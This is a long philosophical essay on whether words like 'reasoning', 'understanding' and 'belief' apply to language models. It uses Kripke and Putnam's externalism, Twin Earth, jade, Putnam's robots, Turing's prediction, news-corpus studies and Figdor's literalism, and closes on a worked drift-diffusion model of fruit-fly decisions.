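# Whether AI systems can be said to reason, understand and believe

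## How examples fix the meaning of a word

People learned the words "reasoning", "understanding" and "belief" by talking about one another. Since about 2020, computer programs called language models have produced text that reads like the work of someone who reasons, understands and believes. Philosophers, engineers and ordinary users disagree about whether these words apply to the programs. Some of the disagreement is about the machines, but much of it is about the words, particularly how a word learned from one set of cases comes to cover, or fails to cover, a case nobody foresaw.

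Suppose a user gives a model a page of constraints and asks which of four colleagues can chair a meeting on Thursday. The model prints a dozen lines that eliminate three of them, one constraint at a time, and then the right name. One observer says the model reasoned its way to the answer, while another says it only appeared to. Both have read the same output, and reading more of it might not bring them any closer to agreement.

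The philosopher Rebecca Lowe, in *Why we should be talking about zombie reasoning*, finds the outputs of AI models amazing but denies that the models reason. In her view, a model produces what a reasoning human would produce, but without the inner life that reasoning requires. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model does reason when it imitates a person thinking aloud, tests the paths it has produced and tries again, even if it lacks the common sense that steadies people when they do the same. Engineers have sometimes been ambiguous on the question. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) points out that a well-known paper on step-by-step prompting says in its title that the technique "elicits reasoning", but leaves open in its text whether the network was really reasoning.

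A language model is an artificial neural network that developers train to predict text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe these networks as layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. The training data is text and code, often trillions of words. The network takes in the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Billions of these adjustments produce a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further on example conversations and on answers that people have ranked. To write a reply, the network predicts a token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text.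 Many current models write a long intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before answering, and *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) notes that companies sell these as "reasoning models".

### Definitions and samples

On the traditional account of meaning, a general word is defined by a list of properties that a thing must have for the word to apply to it. Kant thought that anyone could know that gold is a yellow metal just by examining the concept of gold. Mill took "human being" to stand for rationality, animality and certain bodily features. A looser version of the account requires only most of a cluster of properties. On either version, anyone who knows the word knows the test for applying it, so people can settle a dispute over a new case by checking it against the definition.

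Some researchers treat language models this way. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* compares standard definitions of reasoning with what a transformer (the dominant network design for language models) computes, and concludes that the computation does not meet them. The paper describes a model as a Markov kernel, a rule that assigns probabilities to the next state given the present one. The method's weak point is the choice of definition. According to the position paper *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, researchers on generative AI have not agreed on a working definition of reasoning. Someone who starts from a different definition can reach a different verdict about the same network, and more careful checking will not show which definition is right.

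Saul Kripke attacked the traditional account in *Naming and Necessity*, a series of lectures from January 1970. He imagined people discovering that gold is really blue and looks yellow only because of an optical illusion common wherever it is mined. Newspapers would report that gold had turned out to be blue, not that it didn't exist. A thing can therefore lack a property from the definition and still be gold. A different substance can also have the marks by which people first recognised gold, as iron pyrites, or fool's gold, does. Kripke argues similarly about tigers. They would still be tigers if explorers had miscounted their legs, and a reptile that looked exactly like a tiger would not be one.

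Kripke replaces the definition with a sample. He imagines a ceremony, which he admits is artificial, in which someone points to a batch of items and declares that gold is the substance present in all, or at least "almost all", of them. Anything else made of that substance is also gold. People who have never seen gold learn the word through a chain of other speakers. Because the declaration requires only "almost all" of the items to be gold, a few lumps of fool's gold in the batch don't change what the word means, and people will exclude them after further investigation. If the batch turns out to be thoroughly mixed, people may say that there are two kinds of gold or stop using the word, and Kripke gives no rule for choosing between these responses.

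On this view, the chemists who identified gold as the element with atomic number 79 found out what people had been talking about, without changing the meaning of "gold". Similarly, a biologist who tells a layman that whales are not fish is not changing the meaning of "fish".

### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam reached similar conclusions independently, and the best-known example comes from his essay "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). Twin Earth is a distant planet just like Earth, with inhabitants who speak English, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H2O. It tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a long, complicated formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. In 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry, a man on Earth named Oscar had a duplicate on Twin Earth who shared his every thought and feeling. (The duplicate could not be quite exact, because human bodies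 are mostly water, but philosophers generally set this aside.) Putnam holds that Oscar's word "water" applied to H2O and his duplicate's to XYZ, in 1750 just as much as now. If someone had handed Oscar a jar of XYZ, he would have called it water and been wrong. Since the two men's minds were alike, the difference in what their words applied to came from the liquid around them.

Other speakers also help fix what a word refers to. Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his ideas of the two trees were exactly the same. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because some people can tell the trees apart and everyone else defers to them. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Many people wear gold rings and only a few can test whether a ring is gold, but the word "gold" has the same extension (the set of things to which it correctly applies) for all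 of them. The resulting view, semantic externalism, is that what a word refers to depends partly on the world and on other speakers, and not only on what the speaker has in mind.

The ordinary speaker still has to know something about tigers to acquire the word "tiger". Someone who points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger does not know enough. Putnam calls the required minimum a stereotype, a conventional idea of what a typical member is like, such as that tigers are big cats with stripes. A stereotype helps people recognise things and talk about them, but it does not fix the word's extension, since an albino tiger without stripes is still a tiger.

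On Putnam's view, the stereotype of reasoning doesn't settle the question for either observer of the model. A dozen orderly lines that end in the right answer fit the stereotype very well, but that fit is only evidence of reasoning. Nor can the sceptic rule out reasoning because a rack of processors looks nothing like a person deep in thought, since that is only a difference in appearance.

### Water and jade

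The view of Kripke and Putnam gives a rule for any word K of this sort:

> x is K if and only if x bears the same-kind relation to most of the samples of K.

The same-kind relation is whatever a new thing must share with the samples for the word to apply to it. Speakers commit themselves to this relation when they use a word for a kind of thing, but they need not know what it is. People discover it through inquiry, sometimes centuries later, and their findings are always open to correction.

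For the word "water", the samples are the stuff in the lakes, wells and rivers around English speakers. For Putnam, something is water if it is a liquid that shares the important physical properties of this stuff, and chemists found that being composed of H2O underlies the other properties. XYZ is therefore not water, even if it tastes the same. Kripke adds that H2O would still be water even if it had none of water's usual appearances.

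Jade shows what happens when the samples do not all share one inner structure. People used the word for stones with a characteristic texture, and the stones turned out to be two minerals: jadeite, which contains sodium and aluminium, and nephrite, which contains calcium, magnesium and iron. With "same mineral" as the relation, and a fairly even mixture of samples, the rule picks out neither mineral, because neither accounts for most of the samples. Speakers kept one word for both, though they could have reserved it for jadeite without contradicting any fact of chemistry. Putnam thinks that if H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, people would similarly say that there are two kinds of water. If the samples had so many inner structures that structure ceased to matter, he says, the surface features would determine what the word applies to.

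Some experimental evidence suggests that ordinary speakers do not always follow Putnam's rule. The psychologist Barbara Malt found in 1994 that adults did not count tea or saliva as water, although they believed both were almost entirely H2O. They did count sewer water and radiator water, which they believed contained much less. A liquid's source and use seemed to matter as well as its composition. Putnam had partly allowed for this. He wrote that people's interests affect which physical properties are important, and that someone who only wants to wash the floor may reasonably call XYZ water.

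### One sample, many kinds

If importance depends on interests, a sample alone cannot fix a kind. A gold ring is a piece of gold, a metal object, a solid, an item of jewellery and a sign of marriage, and whoever points at it points at all of these. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because something has to make it true that the speaker means the ring *as gold*. In the 1950s Peter Geach drew attention to the ambiguity of pointing and concluded that a person who gives a name must also supply a sort of thing ("that man"), since otherwise the name might belong to a nose or to a brief slice of a life. Kripke was not convinced that the sort has to be true of the thing. Lot could have named his guests while taking them for men, and the names would still have referred to them, though they were angels. Putnam says that a marker such as "liquid" or "animal" accompanies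 the pointing, spoken or understood. In chemistry such a marker is nearly enough, because "same liquid" leaves few serious candidates for the kind the speaker means.

Examples of reasoning still leave many candidates for what the word "reasoning" refers to. In one agreed example, a manager knows that all the firm's drivers hold a licence and that Ahmed is one of the drivers, and she concludes that Ahmed holds a licence. Her conclusion follows from her premises, but she is also conscious, she has a working brain, and her colleagues can hold her answerable for a mistake. Human examples have these features together, so more of them would not show which feature the word requires. The question arises for language models because they may have some of the features without the others.

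Lowe's answer is self-awareness. She connects it with blame, saying that a person who reasons about whether to kill and then kills is guilty in a way that a non-reasoning thing could never be. Daniel Rothschild chooses differently in *Language and Thought* (2025), though neither of them misdescribes the samples. For his purposes, a system reasons if it produces sensible conclusions, "in the mechanical sense of spitting them out", and he sets aside whatever else accompanies that ability in human minds.

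Lowe supports her choice with examples. She imagines an evil scientist who removes a person's self-awareness for five minutes and manipulates the brain into ordering some signals, and she doubts that anyone would call the result that person's reasoning. She also mentions the knee that jumps under the doctor's mallet and the hands that steer while the driver's mind is elsewhere. A reader commented on her essay that the knee and the hands also lack planning and any connected inference, so these examples cannot show that the lack of self-awareness is what rules out reasoning. This seems right. The same reader objects that consciousness is private, whereas the criteria for an ordinary word must be public. Lowe has a good answer to this if Putnam is right about Oscar. Nobody in 1750 could test for H2O, yet the extension of "water" depended on it. Lowe still needs to give a reason to think that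 consciousness is part of what makes something reasoning, as being H2O makes something water, when it might only regularly accompany reasoning. Rothschild also needs to defend his mechanical sense if it is to be more than a stipulation for his paper.

### Natural kinds and undecided cases

One way to reduce the candidates is to ask which of them are natural kinds, meaning groupings that reflect real structure in the world and so support prediction and explanation. Gold is an example, because once we know that something is gold, we can predict its density, its melting point and how it will behave in acid. Things that someone bought on a Tuesday also form a group, but we can infer almost nothing else about a thing from its membership.

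Philosophers disagree about what makes a kind natural, and their answers affect what a machine would need in order to count as reasoning. For Kripke, a natural kind has an essence, a property its members could not lack, as gold could not lack atomic number 79. If reasoning has an essence, a process either has it or merely resembles reasoning. Essences are hard to find in biology, and Richard Boyd and others have proposed that the members of a kind share a cluster of properties that causal mechanisms hold together, with no single property required. On this view, a model could have many of the properties of reasoning without having all of them. For instance, it might draw valid conclusions on many subjects but make mistakes when someone rewords the question, and it would then be reasonable to say that it partly reasons.

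The account in Magnus's *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds* (2012) requires less metaphysics. A category is a natural kind for a domain if science needs it to predict accurately what things in that domain will do and to explain their features. A pig consists of both molecules and cells, and different inquiries need different divisions. On this account, people and models belong to one kind if a science of thinking would predict and explain less without a category that includes both. An attraction of the account is that researchers can investigate whether this is so. But none of these accounts removes the qua problem, because conscious beings may well form one natural kind and systems that draw valid conclusions another.

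The matter may also still be unsettled. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" for the way earlier use of a word leaves undecided whether it applies to unforeseen cases. Putnam describes such a case, in which explorers on Mars find animals that look just like tigers but have a silicon-based chemistry. He says that whether they are tigers depends on the context. Kripke concedes that "gold" is as vague as "same kind", but adds that the vagueness seldom matters in practice.

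*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025) traces the idea back to Wittgenstein and criticises Waismann for failing to separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. On Putnam's view, Oscar's problem was one of knowledge, because whether a jar of XYZ was water had an answer that he could not have found in 1750. With the silicon tigers, even a complete Martian biology might leave no answer until speakers adopt one. The two observers of the model could be in either situation. If they are ignorant in the way Oscar was, research on networks and on human reasoning can show that one of them is mistaken. If the model is like the silicon tigers, they have to decide how to use the word, and it would help if they said what they want it for.

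### The argument from samples

Externalism makes possible an argument that language models reason. Call it the argument from samples:

1. The word "reasoning" refers to the kind that its samples share, the samples being agreed cases of human reasoning.
2. There is one such kind.
3. Some of what language models do belongs to that kind.
4. So language models sometimes reason, whether or not anyone who used the word had machines in mind.

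The final clause answers a common objection, that "reasoning" was never a word for machines. Oscar's word "water" covered the ice on the moons of Jupiter, though he had never thought about it. Likewise, if speakers used "reasoning" for a kind, the word applies to all members of that kind, including those the speakers never considered.

A sceptic can accept most of this argument and reach the opposite conclusion. The sceptic agrees that the word refers to the kind its samples share, and that there is exactly one such kind, but denies the third step, claiming that nothing language models do belongs to that kind. It follows that models do not reason, however much their output looks like reasoning, just as pyrites is not gold however much it looks like gold. This argument is as valid as the original, so semantic externalism favours neither side. On this view, the dispute depends on what goes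 on in brains and in networks rather than on what people had in mind when they used the word.

Each step can fail. The claim that samples fix the reference of "reasoning" would be false if the word had a plain definition after all. Putnam admits that some words do: a hunter is one who hunts, and no discovery about the inner structure of hunters could show otherwise. If "reasoning" meant only "passing from premises to conclusions that they support", the definition would decide, and the search for a hidden kind would be beside the point. Ordinary use suggests something more. A teacher who has praised a pupil's reasoning withdraws the praise on finding the answer key under the desk, though not a line of the pupil's answer has changed. The teacher cares about the process behind the lines. Putnam also extends his account beyond nouns. If a lemon turned out to be a machine on a machine-tree, he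 says, its "growing" would not be growing, because "grow" is a natural-kind verb. "Reason" may be another. (Sceptics will like the example.)

The claim that there is one kind can fail in two ways. The samples may belong to too many kinds, which is the qua problem again, or they may have no single process behind them. People say that a juror reasons about testimony, a nurse about a dose and a chess player about the next four moves, but psychologists could find that these activities have as little in common as jadeite and nephrite. That would not prove the sceptic right. If a model shared the nurse's process but not the juror's, it would be accurate to say so.

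*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* treats "reasoning" almost like "jade", a word that covers two different minerals. It grants that what models do appears fundamentally different from human reasoning, but still calls it reasoning. However, "jade" covers both minerals because both were among the original samples, whereas models were not among the original samples of "reasoning". A defender who grants a fundamental difference therefore needs more than the comparison with jade. They need either to identify a wider kind that includes people and models or to openly decide to extend the word.

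Research has to determine whether some of what models do belongs to the kind that the examples pick out, and output alone cannot establish that it does. Millière and Buckner describe performance as at best defeasible evidence of competence. A model can give right answers because its training text contained similar questions, or because some superficial pattern accompanies the right answer. It can also give wrong answers for reasons unrelated to the ability in question. They recommend testing models on new problems with careful controls and studying the mechanisms inside the trained network. They also warn sceptics against the "redescription fallacy", which is to argue that because a model learned by predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all it does, and so it cannot be reasoning. This inference leaves out the later stages of training and treats the training objective as a complete description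 of what the system does.

The argument can also be made for "understanding" and "belief", but each word has its own samples, so the argument may work for one word and fail for another. Reasoning, for example, happens over time, while a belief is a state that a person can be in even when asleep.

### Whose words?

The argument from samples concerns whether human words apply to models, but externalism also bears on whether the words a model prints refer to anything, so that "Paris" on the screen names Paris. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) draw on externalism to argue that they may, since the text from which a model learns has a history that ties it to the world. The two questions are easy to confuse because the same philosophers and examples come up in both, but their answers are independent. A road sign that reads "Paris 40 km" refers to Paris without reasoning, and Rothschild points out that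 a system could converse in fluent English while failing almost every question put to it. He also observes that mammals and birds survive by making inferences about causes, places and the minds of other animals, all without words.

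## Old words for new machines such as aircraft and computers

Speakers have often applied old words to new machines, and it is hard to say what they discovered in doing so. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but do not usually say that submarines swim, although no engineer ever established that submarines do not swim. These cases seem hard to reconcile with the argument from samples, according to which people discover whether a word covers a new thing. On that argument, just as chemists found out which lumps were gold, researchers might find out whether language models reason.

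### The islanders and the aeroplane

The philosopher Mark Wilson raised the problem in "Predicate Meets Property" (1982), with a story about an isolated people, the Druids, who see an aeroplane for the first time. In Jackman's version, from *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (1999), every bird on the Druids' island flies and nothing else does. The islanders call these creatures "aves", and they believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are living things. One islander, Edwin, sees an aeroplane overhead and calls it an ave without hesitation. When he later sees one land, he realises that it is not alive and concludes that some aves are not living things.

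Suppose instead that Edwin first sees a plane on the ground. He assumes it is not an ave, and when it takes off he concludes that aves are not the only things that fly. He does not think he has changed the word's meaning in either version. In the first he would say that "ave" had always meant a flying thing, and in the second that it had always meant a bird. His neighbours would agree with him both times. The samples and Edwin's earlier beliefs are the same in both versions, which differ only in the order of his experiences.

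This is awkward for the claim that samples settle what a word applies to. All the islanders' samples are birds, and all of them fly. If being the same kind means being the same sort of animal, planes are not aves, but if it means having the same ability, they are. This is the qua problem again, but the story also shows that speakers can use a word for centuries without noticing that they have left a question open, and then settle it by accident while feeling that they have only recognised what is in front of them. Their feeling of following the old usage is therefore poor evidence that it had already settled the question.

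People may have met language models in both of Edwin's ways. Someone who first met a model by asking it questions is like someone who first saw an aircraft in the air, while someone who first read about weights and next-token prediction is like someone who first saw one on the ground. Human reasoners, the earlier examples of things that reason, both answer questions and have living brains. Each person can therefore point to a feature that all the earlier examples share, and each may feel that the other is misusing the word "reason".

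Wilson suggested, along the lines of Hartry Field's theory of partial reference, that before the plane arrived "ave" partially denoted birds and partially denoted flying things. A sentence containing the word was true only if it was true on both readings. "Some aves are tasty" was true, but "All aves lay eggs" was neither true nor false, because it holds for birds but not for flying things in general. On this account, the first plane changed the word's meaning by making it definite.

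Jackman prefers temporal externalism, the view that later use helps to fix what a word meant earlier. If the first plane appears in the sky, then "ave" meant "flying thing" all along, although nobody could have known it. Jackman uses a lottery example to answer the objection that this requires later events to cause earlier ones. If John's number comes up five days after he buys a ticket, we can truly say that he bought the winning ticket, even though the draw did not change the purchase.

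He also gives an example from zoology. Around 1820 naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" for a type of zebra in Kenya, and a few years later "Chapman's zebra" for a type in what is now Zimbabwe. They then found that the two types interbreed near the Zambezi river and shade into each other. Jackman thinks that if they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species and believed they were using it as before.

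If temporal externalism is correct, the truth of a 1950 claim that no machine could think might depend on how people talk in 2050. Jackman concedes that most people resist this sort of conclusion. In a later paper, *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, he argues that those who credit past speakers with such definite meanings must either count future use or give up the idea that use grounds meaning. He counts later usage only if it keeps enough of the firmly held beliefs and applications that went with the word, and if no rival usage keeps significantly more. If the islanders began to call fish "aves", for example, they would be giving the word a new meaning.

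An externalist of Kripke's sort can resist both accounts by treating "ave" as a word for a natural kind. Birds share an ancestry and an anatomy, whereas flying things, which include bats, bees and aeroplanes, have much less in common. If "ave" named a natural kind, it meant bird from the start, and the Edwin who looked up and called a plane an ave was mistaken. But speakers also have words such as "pet" and "predator", which group animals by what they do or what people do with them, and nothing in the islanders' use of "ave" shows which sort of word it was.

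### Flying, swimming and computing

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1984 that whether machines can think is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. The linguist Noam Chomsky has made a similar comparison with flying. In his view, whether aeroplanes really fly is a matter of decision, not fact, because it depends on whether speakers extend the verb metaphorically. Russian gives this view some support. Its verb *plavat'* covers what both fish and ships do, and this difference from English is in how speakers use words, not in what they know about ships.

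Earlier usage helps explain why English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim. Long before there were aircraft, people said that birds, bees and arrows flew, though arrows do not flap. These had little in common except moving through the air, which an aeroplane also does. "Swim" was mostly used for animals that push themselves along with their bodies. English also had a separate verb, "sail", for vessels, which may be why nobody felt the need to use "swim" for submarines.

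The meaning of "computer" changed more. It was once the job title of people who did calculations. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, points out that Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, used the word only of humans in 1936, but by 1950 was distinguishing "human computers" from "digital computers". Rapaport describes this as promoting the name of a species to the name of a genus, and he thinks that "fly" and "think" can widen in the same way. The word "computer" is now almost never used for people.

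Of the three words, "computer" comes closest to a case where people discovered that an old word already applied to a new machine. Employers wanted human computers to follow set rules and produce correct figures, and the machines did that. Like Putnam's "hunter", the word may have had a plain definition that the machines met. Human computers were also alive and conscious, but few people seem to have thought of this as part of computing. "Reasoning" is a harder case because people disagree about whether an inner life is part of reasoning.

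Dijkstra's comparison is also incomplete because everyone agrees about how a submarine moves and can argue only about whether to call it swimming, while researchers do not yet agree about how language models reach their answers. Someone who asks whether a model reasons may want to know whether it will cope with a problem unlike any in its training text, and agreeing on a verb would not answer that question.

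### Whales, jade and heavy water

Joseph LaPorte argues in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2003) that even the standard examples of scientific discovery involve a choice. On Kripke's view, a biologist who says that whales are not fish reports a finding and leaves the meaning of "fish" unchanged. LaPorte calls this tradition mistaken. He holds that "Whales are mammals, not fish" was vague as earlier speakers used it, and that nothing in their usage made it true or false. Scientists learned a great deal about whales and then refined the meaning of "fish" in a way that made the sentence true. LaPorte thinks speakers do this continually as research advances.

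An unforeseen animal can reveal vagueness in a word such as "mammal", a case of what Waismann called open texture. The platypus has fur and makes milk but lays eggs. Zoologists decided that it was a mammal that lays eggs, but they could have said that it was not quite a mammal.

Similar facts have not always led to similar choices about words, as they should have if the facts dictated the choice. The review of *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts whales with jade. Experts persuaded the public to stop counting whales as fish, but they did not ask anyone to stop using "jade" for two minerals. The reviewer adds that "fish" is not a fully respectable category in biology. A lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon, so a group that contained the lungfish, the salmon and everything descended from their common ancestor would also contain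 cows and whales. Biologists who classified strictly by ancestry could therefore have gone back to counting whales as fish.

The externalist's best answer is that several extensions may be open and some can still fit the samples better than others. LaPorte's own example of heavy water illustrates this. Heavy water contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron, and LaPorte imagines a planet whose oceans consist of it. He argues that people refined a vague word when they counted this liquid as water, rather than discovering that it was a kind of water. Massimi (2012), in *Dwatery ocean*, challenges this account. An externalist has reason to do so, because deuterium has the same atomic number as ordinary hydrogen, forms nearly the same compounds, and is present in small amounts in every lake. To include heavy water, chemists only had to apply to hydrogen the standard they already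 used for every other element. But an animal that drinks only heavy water will eventually die, so a physiologist would have had some reason to exclude it.

The samples therefore leave very little open for gold, a bit more for heavy water, and a good deal for "fish". Placing "reasoning" on this scale requires knowing what the human samples have in common and how much of it a model shares. LaPorte's argument does not support the sceptic, because if earlier use left the word open, then "language models do not reason" was no more settled than "language models reason".

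### Putnam's robots

Putnam once thought that a question of this sort called for a choice. *Robots* (Putnam, 1964), published eleven years before the Twin Earth essay, describes a robot that is also named Oscar. This Oscar is "psychologically isomorphic" to a human being, which means that the simplest psychological account of his behaviour uses the same states and laws as the account of ours, although his body is made of different material. Putnam asks whether Oscar is conscious, using the word as a stand-in for having feelings, thoughts, attitudes and character traits, so the question includes whether Oscar thinks.

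Putnam finds the usual arguments on both sides poor. Some people say that a robot merely plays back its programmer's wit, as a phonograph plays music, or that it has no character of its own because someone could reprogram it. He answers that a robot that learns can make jokes its programmer never thought of, and that a sufficiently advanced surgeon could reprogram a person. He also finds the arguments that Oscar is conscious weak. Suppose that the sensation of red is a brain process, P1, and that Oscar has a different physical process, P2, in the same role. Putnam complains that the theory doesn't help him decide whether the sensation is P1 or P1-or-P2. The only samples are people, who all have P1, so both answers fit, and the islanders have the same problem with "ave".

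Putnam takes more seriously an argument from the philosopher Paul Ziff. If something in the garden looks and grows like a flower but turns out to contain gears and tiny furnaces, we call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. Ziff argued that structure decides whether a thing is alive and that only living things are conscious, so the robot Oscar is not conscious. Putnam replies that Ziff would then have to count a robot made of soft, protoplasm-like material as alive, and a metal robot with the same psychology as a mere machine. He doubts that the meaning of "alive" requires this distinction.

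Putnam supports his own view by imagining that the robots build robots of their own, which he writes as ROBOTS. A robot philosopher wonders whether the ROBOTS are really conscious and thinks there is a hidden fact that no robot can know. From outside, we see no reason to believe in such a fact, and Putnam says we are in the same position with respect to robots as the robots are with respect to ROBOTS. Whether robots are conscious therefore "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". We have to decide whether to treat them as fellow members of our linguistic community, and until we do, the statement that they are conscious has no truth value. Putnam would prefer to extend the concept of consciousness to robots, because he finds discrimination by the hardness of a body as silly as discrimination by skin colour. Rogers Albritton, replying at the same symposium, called him "too ready to give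 robots the vote".

This is consistent with Putnam's later externalism only if psychological words work differently from "water". In 1975 he held that XYZ was not water in 1750, even though nobody had decided the question by then. If "thinking" worked the same way, the robot Oscar would either think or not, whatever anyone decided. Putnam had a reason in 1964 for believing that psychological words are different. He argued that someone who says "I am in pain" is giving a report, not offering a hypothesis that would turn out false if some theory of pain failed. The 1975 essay also leaves room for decisions, since it makes the answer about silicon tigers depend on context. Between the two essays, however, Putnam proposed that mental states are functional states, which a system has because of how its inner states relate to one another and to behaviour. On that view Oscar already has mental states,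 so no decision is needed.

A more important reason not to apply the 1964 conclusion directly to language models is that Putnam stipulated that Oscar has a human psychology, and then asked what remained to be found out. Whether a model has anything like the organisation behind human reasoning is still disputed, so people who made the decision now would be making it without the facts that Putnam assumed.

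### Turing's prediction

In 1950 Turing called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He predicted that by about 2000 both the way people used words and what educated people generally thought would have shifted enough for someone to talk of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This was a bold claim for its time. Rapaport cites a 1958 Merriam-Webster dictionary that defined machines as unintelligent, and Wittgenstein had compared saying that a machine thinks to asking whether the number 3 has a colour.

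Studies of news writing suggest that the change has been smaller than one might expect. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026) draws on 18,032 English-language articles on AI, published from 2022 to 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. Of these, 1,631 were mainly about language models. Among those 1,631, 45.5% described the model as an agent that does things, but only 8.8%, or roughly 140 articles, used openly mental language such as "thinks". Use of such language varied between newspapers but not between regions.

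Jeanine Aune, Matthew Baker, Jo Mackiewicz and Jordan Smith counted mental verbs in news writing from around the world for *Anthropomorphizing Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2025 study summarised by SciTechDaily. The most common of these verbs with "AI" was "needs", which occurred 661 times, usually in sentences like "AI needs large amounts of data", according to Holistic News' *You Think AI Knows What It's Doing. That Illusion Can Be Dangerous*. "ChatGPT knows" occurred 32 times. News From The States reported that the researchers had not expected to find so few mental verbs, and that even "learns" did not always imply, in context, that the program was like a person.

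De Haan (2025) compared 3.4 million tweets with 23,000 news articles and found markedly more humanising language on social media, with "know", "say" and "think" among the frequent verbs. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that such language varied more on TikTok and Reddit than in professional outlets.

Rapaport separates the two halves of Turing's prediction and thinks that the use of words has changed but general educated opinion has not. The figures from news articles fit this fairly well. Nguyen and Wischnewski found that only about 6% of the sentences with a language model as their subject contained a denial that it was an agent, so the articles seldom contradict such language. But most of these sentences do not say that the model thinks, and a reporter can leave a claim unchallenged without believing it. The articles they studied also stop in 2024, and usage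 may have changed since.

### What usage can show

Even if everyone said that machines think, it would not follow that they do. People often use mental words without meaning to describe a mind. A driver says that the car doesn't want to start, and Rapaport repeats the observation that smartphones are not really smart. Nguyen and Wischnewski found that some journalists used human terms as convenient shorthand, while others used them to attack, for example by calling chatbots "bullshitters". A count of verbs does not separate these uses from sincere claims that a model knows something.

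Sincere speakers can also all be wrong at once. On Putnam's view, if traders had brought XYZ to Earth in 1750 and sold it as water, everyone who called it water would have been mistaken. Fluent conversation might similarly mislead a whole population into saying that models reason. People might equally be wrong to deny that models reason, so a survey would prove little whichever answer most people gave.

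Usage matters where the older practice left a question open. If LaPorte or Jackman is right, speakers who settle on one of the permitted extensions are not making a mistake, and their choice helps to make the sentence true. But one cannot tell from a corpus whether the extension was permitted. To find out, one has to compare the new thing with the samples, as chemists did with heavy water. If speakers go beyond what the samples permit, they give the word a new meaning. "Machines think" might then become true, but it would no longer be the claim that the sceptics of 1950 denied. Its truth would not refute them, just as a Russian who says that ships swim does not refute an English sailor who says they don't.

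## Psychological words applied to rats, fruit flies and neurons

Biologists were applying psychological words to unlikely subjects long before language models existed. Their papers describe fruit flies and plants making decisions, neurons having preferences, earthworms learning and bacteria conversing. Specialists use these words to report results to other specialists, so the usage isn't casual. In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), the philosopher Carrie Figdor asks what the words mean in such reports.

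Figdor's answer is literalism, which she explains in *1. The Problem*, the first of four blog posts about the book. It is the view that these uses are literal, and that a verb such as "decide" refers to the same activity whether its subject is a person or a fly. She compares the change in psychology to the one in chemistry when the periodic table gave chemists an objective test of what each word for a substance covered. On her view, human deciding will turn out to be a special case of deciding, not the standard for it.

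A literal statement can still be false. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, Figdor allows that the biology might be bad and that only humans might have psychological properties. In that case, a biologist who wrote that flies decide would have made a mistake, not used a metaphor. Her opponents think such statements are nonsense, metaphors, or uses of the old words in a new technical sense.

### A model of simple decisions

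Figdor relies mainly on two mathematical models. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff developed the drift-diffusion model from experiments on people, and other researchers later fitted it to fruit flies. The temporal-difference model began as an account of how laboratory animals learn, and neuroscientists later fitted it to neurons. For plants and bacteria, she relies on looser similarities in behaviour.

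The drift-diffusion model covers quick choices between two options, such as pressing one key if two pictures match and another if they differ. Krajbich (2026), in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, describes it as an account of decisions made from noisy information, which accumulates until there is enough net evidence for one option. Let x be the net evidence, counted as positive when it favours the correct answer. It starts at zero and changes by

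> dx = v dt + s dW

In each short interval dt, the evidence moves towards the correct answer by v dt, and a random jolt, s dW, pushes it one way or the other. The drift rate v is higher when the pictures are clear, and s is the strength of the noise. If x reaches +a, the person gives the correct answer, and if it reaches −a, the wrong one. The chance of a correct answer is

> 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

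To derive this, let p(x) be the chance of finishing at +a when the evidence is currently x. This chance must equal the average of its possible values an instant later, which gives the equation (s²/2)p″ + vp′ = 0, with p = 1 at +a and p = 0 at −a. The formula is the solution at x = 0.

With v = 0.5, a = 1 and s = 1, the person is right about 73% of the time. Someone more cautious, who waits for twice as much evidence (a = 2), is right about 88% of the time, but the average decision takes more than three times as long. If the experimenter blurs the pictures so that v falls by half, accuracy at a = 1 drops to about 62%. The model therefore reproduces the trade-off between speed and accuracy that psychologists see when people answer noisy questions. To compare the model's decision times with measured reaction times, researchers add a fixed time for seeing the pictures and pressing the key.

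In 2014, DasGupta, Ferreira and Miesenböck fitted the model to fruit flies that had to tell a stronger odour from a weaker one. As the two concentrations came closer together, the flies became slower and less accurate, as the model predicts. *Transient photocurrents in a subthreshold evidence accumulator accelerate perceptual decisions* describes a later experiment of this kind. Each fly smelled an odour at 10 parts per million twelve times, with an electric shock each time. It then entered a narrow chamber with the same concentration at one end and a weaker one at the other, ranging from 1 part per million (easy) to 9 (hard).

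Flies with a mutation in the FoxP gene took longer to choose but were about as accurate as other flies. The model allows for this difference, because a fly that gathers evidence half as fast but waits for twice as much will be right just as often and take four times as long. In humans, mutations in the same family of genes are associated with speech and movement disorders.

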